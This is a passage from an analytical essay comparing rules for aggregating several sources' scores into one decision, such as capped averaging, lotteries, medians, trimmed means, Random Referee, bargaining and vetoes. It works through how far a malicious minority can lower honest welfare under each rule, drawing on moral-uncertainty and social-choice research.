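Everything so far assumes that the scores are genuine. Suppose the malicious source in the ten-source example gives Z a score of a billion and everything else 0. The honest scores for C add up to 7.2, so Z wins, and a score of 7.3 would have been enough. If honest scores lie between 0 and 1, a source with weight w can always make its choice win by giving it a score above (1 − w)/w and everything else 0. For a source with a millionth of the weight, that is about a million, which is as easy to report as 1. If two sources try this, the one that reports the larger number wins.

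This is the practical version of the fanaticism problem in moral philosophy. In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which favours lying, and 1% in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. The expected choiceworthiness of lying is then minus infinity. But Doug should also give some credence to a theory on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong. Both options then have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, so the formula can't be used to choose between them.

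Infinite scores aren't necessary. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, imagine a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains one person who has collapsed. The left-hand room has four residents, with a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot has 0.99 credence in a form of utilitarianism that scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. It has 0.01 credence in a duty-based theory that scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The averages are

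left: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99
right: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

so the robot goes right, against the theory in which it has 99% credence. With these scores, the duty-based theory would prevail at any credence above 1 in 9,001.

Szabo and colleagues turn this into a definition. They call a group of theories dominant if the rule ranks the actions just as it would with that group alone, but would rank them differently with only the remaining theories. A rule is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and actions you start with, you can add theories with a total credence of at most k that become dominant. This must hold for every starting point because a rule isn't fanatical just for letting a theory with 1% credence break a tie. If a rule is k-fanatical for every k between 0 and 0.5, they call it Pascalian, after Pascal's Wager.

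Maximising expected choiceworthiness has been proved to be Pascalian. The proof adds a theory whose scores for any two actions are so far apart that the existing theories can't make up the difference. An attacker could do the same. If we read "theories" as "sources", the proof shows that saboteurs with any positive share of the weight can control uncapped averaging on any menu of actions. Szabo and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a trimmed mean or a median.

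MacAskill and colleagues, who defend expected choiceworthiness, note that ordinary expected value has the same problem, since a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven would outweigh everything else. They expect any solution there to work for moral theories too. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, defends accepting such conclusions, so on that view there may be little to solve. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that decision theory has a good enough solution. In any case, the comparison fails when a source is hostile. The size of a natural risk doesn't depend on the rule we use to respond to it, whereas a saboteur picks a number like a billion because the rule adds numbers up.

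### Capping and rescaling the scores

The more useful reply is to limit the scores. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best option as equally good and its worst as equally bad. This is range normalisation, the 0-to-1 rescaling that turns weighted averaging into capped averaging. The rationale is that each theory's influence should be proportional to its credence.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that range normalisation fails to achieve this if it covers all possible decisions at once. Suppose Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from saving 10 billion lives down to forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. The other 1% is in a theory that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. Matching the ends of the two scales makes a single lie as bad as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. Sophie then shouldn't lie to a murderer to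 save a family, even if Sophie's credence in the second theory falls to 0.000001%.

They prefer variance normalisation, which subtracts a theory's average score from each of its scores and divides the results by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. They justify this geometrically. A theory that scores every option the same has no influence, and the distance from a theory's scores to the nearest set of equal scores is proportional to their standard deviation. Giving every theory the same standard deviation therefore gives each equal influence.

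Variance normalisation, though, protects less well against a saboteur than the 0-to-1 scale does. If a source scores one option above all the others and ties the rest, the normalised gap between its favourite and the rest is m/√(m − 1) on a menu of m options. That is about 2.3 with four options and about 100 with 10,001. An honest source that likes half the menu and dislikes the other half always has a gap of 2. A saboteur can therefore gain influence on a long menu by concentrating on one option, whereas on the 0-to-1 scale the gap never exceeds 1.

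Sophie's problem also disappears if we rescale for each decision separately. If the only options are lying and not lying, each theory's higher-ranked act gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the theory with 99% of the credence determines the choice.

This protection also makes averaging less sensitive to stakes. In the example of Kira's dinner, after rescaling, the view that only human welfare matters gives the pie 1 and the curry 0, just as it would if the difference in enjoyment were a grave matter. If that view puts the linguine halfway between them, the linguine averages at least 0.70 and the curry at most 0.60. The linguine wins, although the curry was the plausible choice when the scores reflected the real stakes. Szabo and colleagues similarly argue that some moral prohibitions are meant to outweigh almost everything else, so these differences in magnitude can't simply be "normalised away".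 A designer who trusts the sources has reason to agree, but one who doesn't can't tell whether a score of a billion is sincere or hostile, and so has to limit it either way.

### What the cap guarantees

With every score between 0 and 1, we can calculate the most that malicious sources can cost the honest ones. Let A(x) be the honest welfare of option x, let M(x) be the average score that the malicious sources report for it, and let ε be their share of the weight. Capped averaging picks the option with the highest value of

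(1 − ε)A(x) + εM(x).

Suppose it picks y when the best option for the honest sources is b. Then y's total is at least as high as b's:

(1 − ε)A(y) + εM(y) ≥ (1 − ε)A(b) + εM(b).

Rearranging gives

A(b) − A(y) ≤ ε/(1 − ε) × (M(y) − M(b)).

The last bracket is at most 1, because the cap applies to the malicious sources too. So the chosen option's honest welfare is within ε/(1 − ε) of the best available, or about 0.111 when ε is 0.1. Like the lottery's bound, this one holds for any number of options, even if the malicious sources coordinate and submit last.

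The actual loss is often zero. In the ten-source example, C leads P by 7.2 to 5.4 among the honest sources. One malicious source can add at most 1 to P's total and can't raise Z's total above 1, so C still wins, with honest welfare of 0.80.

To cause the full loss, a saboteur needs an option almost as good as the best one. Suppose all nine honest sources score X at 1, Y at 8/9 and Z at 0, while the one malicious source scores Y at 1 and X at 0. X and Y then tie on a total of 9, and if the tie goes to Y, honest welfare falls by 1/9. This equals ε/(1 − ε) when ε = 1/10, so no smaller bound could be correct for every case. With a small ε, saboteurs can overturn close decisions but can't impose an option that the honest sources find much worse on average.

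The qualification "on average" matters because some honest sources can lose far more than the average. Without C on the original menu, P leads Q by 5.4 to 4.5 among the honest sources. The malicious source can add 1 to Q, which then wins by 5.5 to 5.4. Average honest welfare drops only from 0.6 to 0.5, but each of the five P-supporters drops from 1 to 0.1.

The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. The possible loss is 0.25 when malicious sources hold a fifth of the weight and 0.5 when they hold a third. At one half it reaches 1, the full length of the scale, so the guarantee rules out no loss. For example, if every honest source scores X at 1 and Z at 0, malicious sources with half the weight can force a tie by scoring X at 0 and Z at 1.

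The cap also stops averaging from being fanatical under the definition used by Szabo and colleagues. When all the existing sources score one option 1 and another 0, newcomers with less than half the weight can't change the order. But a rule avoids being fanatical under this definition if there is just one menu where newcomers can't change the order. A small group can still decide the outcome when the honest sources' totals are close.

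### Exaggerating within the cap

The guarantee depends on honest sources reporting their true scores, but the cap gives them no reason to. A source that expects a close contest between two options has the most influence by giving its preferred option a 1 and the other a 0, even if its true scores are less extreme.

Three dishonest P-supporters were enough to defeat C in the ten-source example. If all five P-supporters score C at 0 instead of 0.8, C's total among the nine falls from 7.2 to 3.2, while P stays at 5.4 and Q at 4.5, so P wins. The P-supporters each gain 0.2, the Q-supporters each lose 0.7, and the average true score of the nine falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

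This also lets the malicious source change the winner. It could not overturn C's lead under honest scoring, but P now leads Q by only 0.9, so the malicious source can score Q at 1 and make it win by 5.5 to 5.4. The average true score is then 0.5, a loss of 0.3, which exceeds the guaranteed limit of 0.111. The P-supporters' lie has backfired, since they get 0.1 instead of the 0.8 they would have had from C. They could prevent this by also scoring Q at 0, which reduces its total to 5. But if the Q-supporters respond by scoring P at 0, P's total also falls to 5 and the two options tie.

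Exaggeration doesn't always defeat a compromise. If the P-supporters had thought the real contest was between C and Q, they would have raised C to 1 instead of lowering it to 0. The outcome depends on what sources believe about one another, as it does in approval voting, where voters accept or reject each candidate. Capped averaging becomes something like approval voting once everyone reports only 0s and 1s. The scores then no longer measure how much each source cares, which was one of the main reasons for averaging them.

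Strategic exaggeration is not a problem for MacAskill and colleagues, because they aggregate moral theories, which cannot misreport their own scores. In an AI system, however, somebody has to write down those scores, and a person who wants a particular result can exaggerate them.

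## The case for rules in between

In the ten-source example, the lottery never picks the compromise C, and capped averaging picks it only while enough sources report honestly. Several writers think a designer can avoid both problems by keeping most of one rule and changing the part that causes the trouble. A designer can ignore extreme scores, hold a vote between two random options, draw several sources instead of one, let the sources bargain before the draw, or let a large majority strike out the worst options first. Each of these changes helps in the example but gives up a guarantee that one of the original rules had.

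### Trimmed means and medians

Statisticians often protect an average from extreme numbers by discarding them, and Szabo and colleagues adapt this idea to sources with unequal weights. For each option, their k-trimmed mean orders the sources from lowest score to highest, drops sources from the bottom until dropping another would remove more than a share k of the weight, does the same from the top, and averages the rest. The option with the highest trimmed mean wins.

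Suppose k is 0.1 and the malicious source scores Z at a billion and everything else at 0. The rule drops the billion because it is the highest score for Z, and only zeros remain. For C, the rule drops the malicious source's 0 and one of the nine scores of 0.8, which leaves an average of 0.8. C wins without any cap on the scores. The rule also prevents the firefighting robot's fanaticism, because the duty-based theory has only 1% of the credence and drops out for both rooms.

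Szabo and colleagues prove that the k-trimmed mean is not fanatical for groups with a share of k or less, but is fanatical if the limit on their share is any higher. If two of the ten sources were saboteurs, trimming a tenth from each end would remove one of their scores of a billion and leave the other. The designer needs to know roughly how many saboteurs to expect. A large k is safer against saboteurs, but it can also discard the extreme score that an honest source gives to an option it considers catastrophic.

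Trimming doesn't prevent exaggeration either. If three P-supporters score C at 0 instead of 0.8, and the saboteur scores everything except Z at 0, C has four zeros and six scores of 0.8. After trimming, C averages 0.5 and P averages 0.55, so P wins.

As k rises towards one half, the trimmed mean approaches the median. The highest-median rule picks the option with the highest median score. An option's median is the score with at most half the weight above it and at most half below, or the average of the two middle scores if there is a tie. Szabo and colleagues prove that this rule is not fanatical at any k below one half. When malicious sources hold a tenth of the weight, the median falls between about the 44th and 56th percentiles of the honest scores, however extreme the malicious scores are.

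The median's drawback is that a bare majority can decide everything. Among the nine honest sources, P's median is 1 because five score it at 1, while C's median is 0.8 and Q's is 0.1. The rule picks P, with honest welfare of 0.6, and the four Q-supporters' scores have no effect on the choice. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that a theory with more than half the credence overrides all the others, however high the stakes are for them. They suggest a trimmed mean with a moderate k may be the better compromise.

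Adding the saboteur can help the honest sources. If it scores Z at 1 and everything else at 0, P's median drops to 0.55 and C wins, which is better for the honest sources than P, the winner without the saboteur. A cleverer saboteur would score P at 1, so that P still wins. It can't do more harm than that, because Q's median can't rise above 0.55 and C's can't fall below 0.8.

The rule isn't strategyproof. Suppose the saboteur has scored everything except Z at 0 and three P-supporters have also scored C at 0. C's median is still 0.8. If a fourth P-supporter scores C at 0, C's median drops to 0.4 and P wins. This is an instance of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, cited by Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, which says that with three or more options, any strategyproof rule that involves no chance and allows every option to win is a dictatorship.

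### Medians of positions

The theorem assumes that sources may rank the options in any order. A median can be strategyproof if the options lie on a scale and each source wants the result as close as possible to its own target. Suppose the sources are setting how blunt a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, and the rule takes the median of their targets. If the median is 6, a source with a target of 8 gains nothing by reporting 10, because both numbers are above the median and it stays at 6. Reporting a number below 6 could only move the median further from 8. For this reason, Kleine Buening and colleagues use medians in their method for training reward models.

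With several scales, the simplest extension is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median on each scale separately. When every scale is a yes-or-no question, this amounts to majority voting on each question. The coordinate-wise median remains strategyproof for sources that measure closeness by straight-line distance, since a lie about one scale affects only that scale. *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ* (2025) notes that with two scales it is the only deterministic rule that is strategyproof, treats sources alike and never picks a point when another would be better for every source.

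This protection against lying applies to individuals but not to groups. Suppose three sources are setting how much humour, detail and caution a chatbot should have. Each wants one unit of a different trait, so their targets are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median on every scale is 0, so the chatbot gets none of the three traits and each source is a distance of 1 from its target. If all three lie and report (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), that becomes the result, and each is about 0.82 from its target. Since all three prefer this to the honest result, the efficiency found with two scales does not extend to three.

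The coordinate-wise median is still hard to beat. *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ* reports that, with d scales, its total distance from the sources' targets is at most √d times the smallest possible. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) proves that, with three or more sources and any number of scales, no strategyproof rule that treats sources alike has a better worst case. A rule that treats them differently can do better with four sources and at least three scales, but this advantage disappears as the number of sources grows.

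The coordinate-wise median's treatment of minorities is harder to defend. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine a proposal for self-driving cars facing unavoidable accidents. Each person's moral views become a list of weights on features of the outcome, such as who would be killed, and the car uses the average of everyone's lists. Their model has two groups, and everyone within a group agrees. Averaging lets the minority win less than its proportional share of the disputed cases, even when everyone is honest. Under the coordinate-wise median, the majority wins all of them. Random dictatorship gives the minority exactly its proportional share.

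The geometric median treats all the scales together, choosing the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the reported targets. Each source in effect pulls the result towards its own target with the same force, however far away the target is, so a saboteur gains nothing from distance alone. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) explains that moving a report directly away from the geometric median leaves the result unchanged.

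Changing the direction of the pull does affect the result. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three sources, one of which has a target extremely far to the right. Three equal forces balance only when they are 120 degrees apart. Since the distant source always pulls to the right, the direction of the second source's pull is fixed too, and the result must lie on a fixed line through the second source's target. If the third source reports honestly, the result is the point where the direction to its target makes a 60-degree angle with this line. The point on the line nearest to that target is further along, where the angle is 90 degrees. By reporting a different target, the third source can move the result there and cut the distance to its true target by a factor of about 1.15.

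That factor is small, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that other arrangements of targets can make the gain from lying as large as you like. The worst cases occur when the other targets fall nearly on one line, as in a polarised debate. A strategic source then does best by reporting a target closer to that line, which makes the debate look more polarised and gives the next source more reason to do the same.

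The geometric median resists sabotage because no colluding minority can move the result wherever it likes. The gains from lying are also bounded when there are many sources and their targets are drawn independently from a sufficiently smooth distribution. So the geometric median is better suited to a designer who is worried about a few saboteurs among honest sources than to one who expects every source to be strategic.

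### A majority vote between two random options

Another approach is to draw two options at random and have the sources vote between them. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen call this "random-majority". It is strategyproof because no source can affect which pair is drawn, and with only two options, a source can't gain by voting for the one it likes less.

The ten-source example has six possible pairs. The last column covers the case where the malicious source always votes for whichever option is worse on average for the honest sources.

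| Pair | Nine honest sources | With the malicious source |
|---|---|---|
| P and C | P wins 5–4 | P wins 6–4 |
| P and Q | P wins 5–4 | 5–5, coin flip |
| P and Z | P wins 9–0 | P wins 9–1 |
| C and Q | C wins 5–4 | 5–5, coin flip |
| C and Z | C wins 9–0 | C wins 9–1 |
| Q and Z | Q wins 9–0 | Q wins 9–1 |

Expected honest welfare is 0.65 without the saboteur and about 0.617 with it. Under the lottery, it is 0.556 and 0.50. C now sometimes wins, although no source ranks it first, and Z never wins. More generally, malicious sources with less than half the votes can't make Z beat an option that every honest source prefers to it.

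If the menu contains two terrible options and the draw picks both, one of them wins whatever the honest sources do. The draw may also leave out the best option, even when no source is adversarial. If all nine honest sources ranked P first, P would still win only half the time, because it appears in three of the six possible pairs.

Long menus make this much worse. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen find that with m options the rule's welfare ratio can be as low as roughly 1/m², compared with roughly 1/m for the lottery. For example, suppose there are ten options, and 49% of sources love P and put Q last, 49% love Q and put P last, and the remaining 2% put both at the bottom. Almost nobody cares for the other eight options, but each of them would beat either P or Q by 51 to 49. P or Q can therefore win only if the draw picks both of them, a 1 in 45 chance, whereas the lottery would pick one or the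 other 98% of the time. A vote between random options works best on a short menu that someone has already checked for terrible options.

### Drawing a small panel

The lottery gives a saboteur full control whenever the draw picks it. If the designer draws three sources instead and requires two of them to agree, one saboteur is not enough. With ε at 0.1 and independent draws, the probability that malicious sources hold at least two of three seats is

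3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

For at least three of five seats it is about 0.0086.

A panel also needs a procedure for when its members disagree. *Random Dictators with a Random Referee* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2018) proposes a rule called Random Oligarchy. Three randomly drawn sources each name their favourite option. Any option named by at least two of them wins, and otherwise one of the three is picked at random. In the ten-source example, the probability that the panel names P, Q and Z once each is 6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.12, and Z then wins a third of the time, which contributes 0.04. Adding the 0.028 probability that at least two members name Z gives Z a total probability of 0.068. Expected honest welfare is 0.52, only slightly better than the lottery's 0.50.

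If the honest sources all have different favourites, the panel is worse than the lottery, because only malicious members can agree with each other. Z then wins with probability ε + ε² − ε³, which is 0.109 when ε is 0.1.

Random Referee, the main rule that Fain and colleagues propose, fixes this. It draws two sources to name their favourites and a third to choose between them. Suppose every honest source ranks Z below every other honest source's favourite. Z can then win in only two ways:

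- both proposers are malicious, with probability 0.1² = 0.01
- one proposer and the referee are malicious, with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.018

The total is again 0.028, but here it doesn't depend on how much the honest sources disagree with one another. In the ten-source example, expected honest welfare is 0.54, even if a malicious referee always picks Q over P. Adding more proposers would be a mistake, because with ten, a malicious referee would probably find Z among the proposals, and Z's chance of winning would rise to about 6.5%. Fain and colleagues note that with very many proposers the rule turns back into random dictatorship, since the referee can nearly always find its favourite.

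Fain and colleagues designed Random Referee to reduce risk, not to guard against saboteurs. They treat sources and options as points in space and measure how badly an option serves a source by the distance between them. Random dictatorship's expected total distance is at most three times the minimum. The proven limit for Random Referee is worse, at about 4.6 times. But a low average can still allow rare disasters, so they also compare the expected square of the total distance with the square of the minimum.

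If 99 sources are close together and one is far away, the total distance from the sources to the chosen option is about 99 times as large for the outlier's favourite as for the cluster's. Random dictatorship picks the outlier's favourite 1% of the time, so the expected square of that total is about 99 times the minimum. Random Referee picks it about 0.03% of the time, which lowers the ratio to about 4. Fain and colleagues prove that this ratio never exceeds 21 for Random Referee, while for random dictatorship it can grow in proportion to the number of options. Their proof relies on Random Referee choosing a good option whenever at least two of the three sources it draws are close to the best option, which is also why the rule limits the influence of a malicious minority.

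Neither Random Referee nor Random Oligarchy is strategyproof, and the paper that introduced them explicitly leaves out the question of whether sources will report truthfully. Under Random Referee, a proposer whose favourite is unlikely to be chosen by the referee may do better by naming a popular second choice. Random Oligarchy creates the same incentive. Suppose eight sources name C, the saboteur names Z, and the remaining source prefers P. That source's expected score is about 0.774 if it names P and about 0.778 if it names C. The gain is tiny, but it means that Random Oligarchy lacks the lottery's guarantee of honest reporting. If everyone names a true favourite, C never wins under either rule.

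### Bargaining before the draw

Bargaining can give C a chance of winning again. Newberry and Ord suggest imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates negotiate, and then each casts one vote. Under what Newberry and Ord call proportional chances voting, an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This works like drawing one ballot at random, but they dislike the name "random dictator" because the ballot drawn may be a vote for a compromise.

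Without a deal, the lottery in the ten-source example gives each P-supporter an expected score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.54 and each Q-supporter 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.45. If all nine agree to vote for C, it wins with probability 0.9, and each supporter's expected score rises to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Even a majority has a reason to compromise, because each vote it wins over reduces the chance of an outcome it dislikes.

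The deal has to be binding. If the other eight keep to it, a P-supporter who secretly votes for P gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.74. If everyone reasons this way, they are back at 0.54 and 0.45.

In the version that Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) give in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, each theory gets a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to your credence in it, and before the draw the theories can sign binding contracts about what they will do if they win. In one of their examples, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. You are evenly split between a theory on which all these animals count equally and one on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns all those in the other, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. A coin toss between the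 theories' preferred options has an expected value of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither shaft is worth 6 + 12 = 18 on the first and 6 + 3 = 9 on the second, so the theories sign a contract to block neither.

#### Bargaining as if a lottery will follow

The deal on C still leaves Z with a 10% chance. Newberry and Ord avoid this with a trick that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) described in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*. The delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the parliament takes the option with the most votes. Expecting a lottery gives the majority a reason to compromise on C, which then wins for certain, with honest welfare of 0.80.

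The trick works only while the delegates don't know about it. If they knew that the option with the most votes would win, the five P-supporters could refuse to bargain and beat the four Q-supporters, unless the saboteur voted for Q and forced a tie. Newberry and Ord accept that real members of parliament would see through the deception in time, but say we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. That assumption is reasonable for a person thinking through several moral theories. But a company using the trick on human raters would have to deceive them repeatedly, and the raters who study the system most closely may be the ones trying to manipulate it.

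Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a similar variant, in which you take whichever option would be most likely to win after the contracts are signed. The difference matters most when no compromise exists. Suppose you have 10% credence in a theory that requires you to push a man in front of a trolley to save two strangers, and 90% in one that forbids it. With nothing to trade between the theories, you would push the man 10% of the time under the lottery version and never under the variant. The three disagree about the lottery version. One finds randomising plausible here, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

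#### What a saboteur can demand

Bargaining also lets a hostile source extract concessions. Once the nine honest sources have agreed on C, the remaining vote for Z lowers the expected value for each of them from 0.80 to 0.72. They would gain by trading any concession that loses them less than 0.08 each for that vote, such as letting the tenth source decide some other question at a loss of 0.05 each. A source that only wanted to do harm would refuse, because the concession would hurt the others less than the vote for Z. But a source with ordinary aims could pretend to want Z in order to win the concession. Newberry and Ord count it as an advantage that everyone has a reason to bargain with small minorities. It is an advantage when the minorities are sincere moral theories, but when they are people, it rewards threats.

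A saboteur has more power if an agreement needs everyone's consent. This is how the Nash bargaining solution works, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply to moral uncertainty. It picks the option, or mixture of options, that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ,

where uᵢ is source i's expected score from the agreement, dᵢ is its score if the talks fail, and wᵢ is its weight. Multiplying all of a source's scores by a thousand doesn't change the answer, so reporting a billion is useless. No source can end up below dᵢ, because it would refuse to sign.

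Suppose the lottery decides the outcome if the talks fail, and the tenth source scores Z at 1 and everything else at 0. The product is then highest when C has a probability of about 87.4% and Z about 12.6%. Honest welfare is about 0.70, slightly less than the 0.72 the nine honest sources could get by agreeing without the saboteur. Z's probability is also higher than the 10% it had in the plain lottery, because the saboteur agrees only in exchange for a better chance of Z.

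The saboteur can do more damage by lying. Suppose it reports scores of 1 for Z, 0.99 for P and Q, and 0 for C. The lottery would give it 0.991 by these scores, so it appears to lose from almost any agreement that includes C. No agreement then improves on the lottery for everyone, the talks fail, and honest welfare is 0.50. Unanimity therefore lets a single saboteur block the compromise, but the saboteur can't leave the honest sources worse off than they would be under the lottery.

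This floor depends on what happens when talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider other fallbacks, including doing nothing and an imaginary outcome in which every theory gets its lowest available score. If failure would be very bad for one side and harmless to the other, the second side can dictate terms. Suppose a theory with 99% credence prefers option A to option B by one unit, and a theory with 1% credence prefers B. If failure is no worse than A for the small theory, but more than 99 units worse than B for the large one, the Nash solution picks B. A saboteur who can make failure painful for everyone else would exploit this, so the lottery is a safer fallback.

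#### Which decisions belong in one bargain

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that averaging on a suitable common scale is better than bargaining. One of their objections is that the answer depends on how you divide up your decisions. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. Jenny's credence is evenly split between two theories, which score the combinations like this:

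| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the theories bargain over each choice separately, they have nothing to trade, so Jenny flips a coin for each choice and both theories expect 0. If they bargain over both choices together, each concedes the choice it cares less about, and both get 9. Combining all the decisions of a lifetime would allow the most trades, but nobody could work out the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any smaller grouping is arbitrary.

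Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the natural grouping is whatever a person can decide now. Jenny can settle both questions at once, so they belong together. This is a fair answer for one person's deliberation, but it is less clear what it would mean for an AI system that could plan thousands of decisions in advance. A larger bundle also gives a hostile source more to threaten.

The other objection concerns risk. The Nash solution can favour splitting a donation between two charities, which many people find attractive, but it rates tossing a coin and giving everything to one of them as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like splitting would accept the coin toss.

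### Vetoes before the draw

A simpler way to deal with Z is to remove it before the draw. Suppose each of the ten sources can veto as many options as it likes, and any option with at least seven vetoes is removed. The nine honest sources veto Z. The P-supporters might also veto Q, but even with the saboteur's help they would have only six vetoes, so Q stays.

The designer then runs the lottery on P, C and Q. The saboteur's most harmful choice is now Q, so P and Q each have a probability of one half, and expected honest welfare is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55, up from 0.50 when Z is on the menu. The saboteur still controls a tenth of the probability, but can no longer put it on an option that almost everyone rejects.

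The threshold matters a great deal. If six vetoes are enough, the five P-supporters and the tenth source can strike out Q together. In return, the tenth source could ask the P-supporters not to veto Z, which would leave four vetoes against it. The four Q-supporters would then name C, giving P a probability of 0.5, C 0.4 and Z 0.1. The P-supporters' expected score would rise from 0.55 to 0.82, the Q-supporters' would fall from 0.55 to 0.37, and the tenth source would regain its chance of Z. Average honest welfare would rise to 0.62, so a source that cared only about lowering it would refuse the deal, but one that wanted Z would accept.

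A safe threshold must be low enough for all the honest sources to reach together without help, but too high for any one honest group to reach with the saboteurs' help. If the saboteurs hold a share ε of the total weight, and the largest honest group that might combine against the others holds a share g, the threshold must be above g + ε and no higher than 1 − ε. This is possible only if g is below 1 − 2ε, so no safe threshold exists if that group holds 80% or more of the weight when ε is 0.1, or 40% or more when ε is 0.3.

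Vetoes also bring back strategic reporting. If six sources have already vetoed Q, a seventh that mildly dislikes Q has a reason to claim Q is unacceptable. A different threshold would only change which source has this incentive.

Gibbard's theorem implies that, with three or more options, no rule based on rankings can be strategyproof, be ex post efficient, and never pick an option that all but one of the sources put last. Random dictatorship is the only ranking-based rule that meets the first two requirements, and it fails the third whenever it draws the one source that likes Z. Vetoes give up strategyproofness but can meet the other two requirements if sources veto sincerely, because a source that finds an option unacceptable will also veto everything it likes less. The vote between two random options gives up efficiency, since it can pick an option even when every source prefers one that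 was not drawn.

Random Oligarchy and Random Referee always pick some source's favourite, so they are ex post efficient when reports are honest. Since they are not random dictatorships, the theorem implies they can't be strategyproof.

A designer can still combine strategyproof rules by choosing between them at random, as long as the probabilities are fixed in advance. Suppose a coin flip decides whether to run the lottery or the vote between two randomly chosen options. In the ten-source example, Z's chance of winning falls from 10% to 5%, and expected honest welfare is about 0.56. But an option that every source ranked first would win only 75% of the time.

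## How much harm a malicious minority can do

Malicious sources with a tenth of the weight (ε = 0.1) can lower honest welfare by at most 0.10 under the lottery and by at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 0.11, under capped averaging. These limits are too close to give a designer much reason to prefer either rule, but the losses arise differently. Under the lottery, malicious sources choose the outcome a tenth of the time, whatever the honest sources want. Under capped averaging, they usually change nothing but occasionally decide the outcome alone. Which rule is safer depends mostly on how united the honest sources are and how well the designer knows ε.

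### Ten sources under every rule

The table applies each rule to the ten-source example. Of the nine honest sources, five favor P and four favor Q, and all nine like the compromise C. The one malicious source wants Z and always does the most harm it can. The honest sources report truthfully unless otherwise noted.

| Rule | The malicious source's best move | Honest welfare | Chance of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
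| Uncapped averaging | Score Z at a billion | 0.00 | 100% |
| Capped averaging | None works | 0.80 | 0 |
| Capped averaging, honest sources back only their favourites | Score Q at 1 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Lottery | Name Z | 0.50 | 10% |
| Lottery after the honest sources agree on C | Name Z | 0.72 | 10% |
| Highest median | Score P at 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping a tenth from each end | None works | 0.80 | 0 |
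| Random pair, then a majority vote | Vote for the worse option | 0.617 | 0 |
| Random Referee | Name Z, and pick the worse option as referee | 0.54 | 2.8% |
| Lottery after a veto that needs seven sources | Name Q | 0.55 | 0 |

Without a cap on scores, one source can control the average by giving a huge score, as in the firefighting example from Szabo and colleagues. A cap of 1 prevents this, but the malicious source can still do some damage if the honest sources exaggerate. When each honest source scores its favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, P has 5 points and Q has 4. The malicious source then adds its point to Q, which creates a tie, and a coin flip decides the outcome.

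A binding agreement on C, like those Newberry and Ord imagine between moral theories, improves nine out of ten lottery draws but leaves the tenth unchanged. Of the remaining rules, only Random Referee can select Z, which happens when malicious sources fill at least two of the three seats. Under the highest median, the bare majority gets P instead of C.

Capped averaging never does worse than the plain lottery here. As long as the five P-supporters give P a score of 1, Z can't beat P, so the worst possible winner is Q, with honest welfare of 0.50. (The saboteur can make Q win if only the P-supporters exaggerate, and they do so only against C.) However, the example favors averaging because the honest sources form just two blocs, each much bigger than the saboteur, and because the designer knows that ε is 0.1.

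### How far a minority can pull an average

Feffer and colleagues worked out how much influence a minority has when sources report general principles instead of scores for particular options. They examined a method from *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) that averages people's lists of moral weights for self-driving cars. The method uses data on about 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million people from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors judge 13 dilemmas per session, such as whether a car should spare a group of pedestrians or its own passengers.

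Feffer and colleagues model two groups, with the minority making up a share α of the population. They treat each group's list of weights as a vector of length 1, so nobody gains influence by reporting bigger weights. The rule adds the vectors, weighted by group size, and the car follows the direction of the sum.

They also assume that the difference between the two outcomes in a dilemma is equally likely to point in any direction. The share of dilemmas on which two arrows disagree is then the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Arrows at right angles disagree half the time, and opposite arrows disagree every time. As Feffer and colleagues show in a longer version of the paper, the minority's share of the disputed cases is

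(angle between the average and the majority's arrow) / (angle between the two groups' arrows).

For a minority of 30%, with everyone reporting honestly, this gives:

| Angle between the two groups | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 30° | 29.6% |
| 90° | 25.8% |
| 150° | 12.5% |
| 170° | 4.3% |

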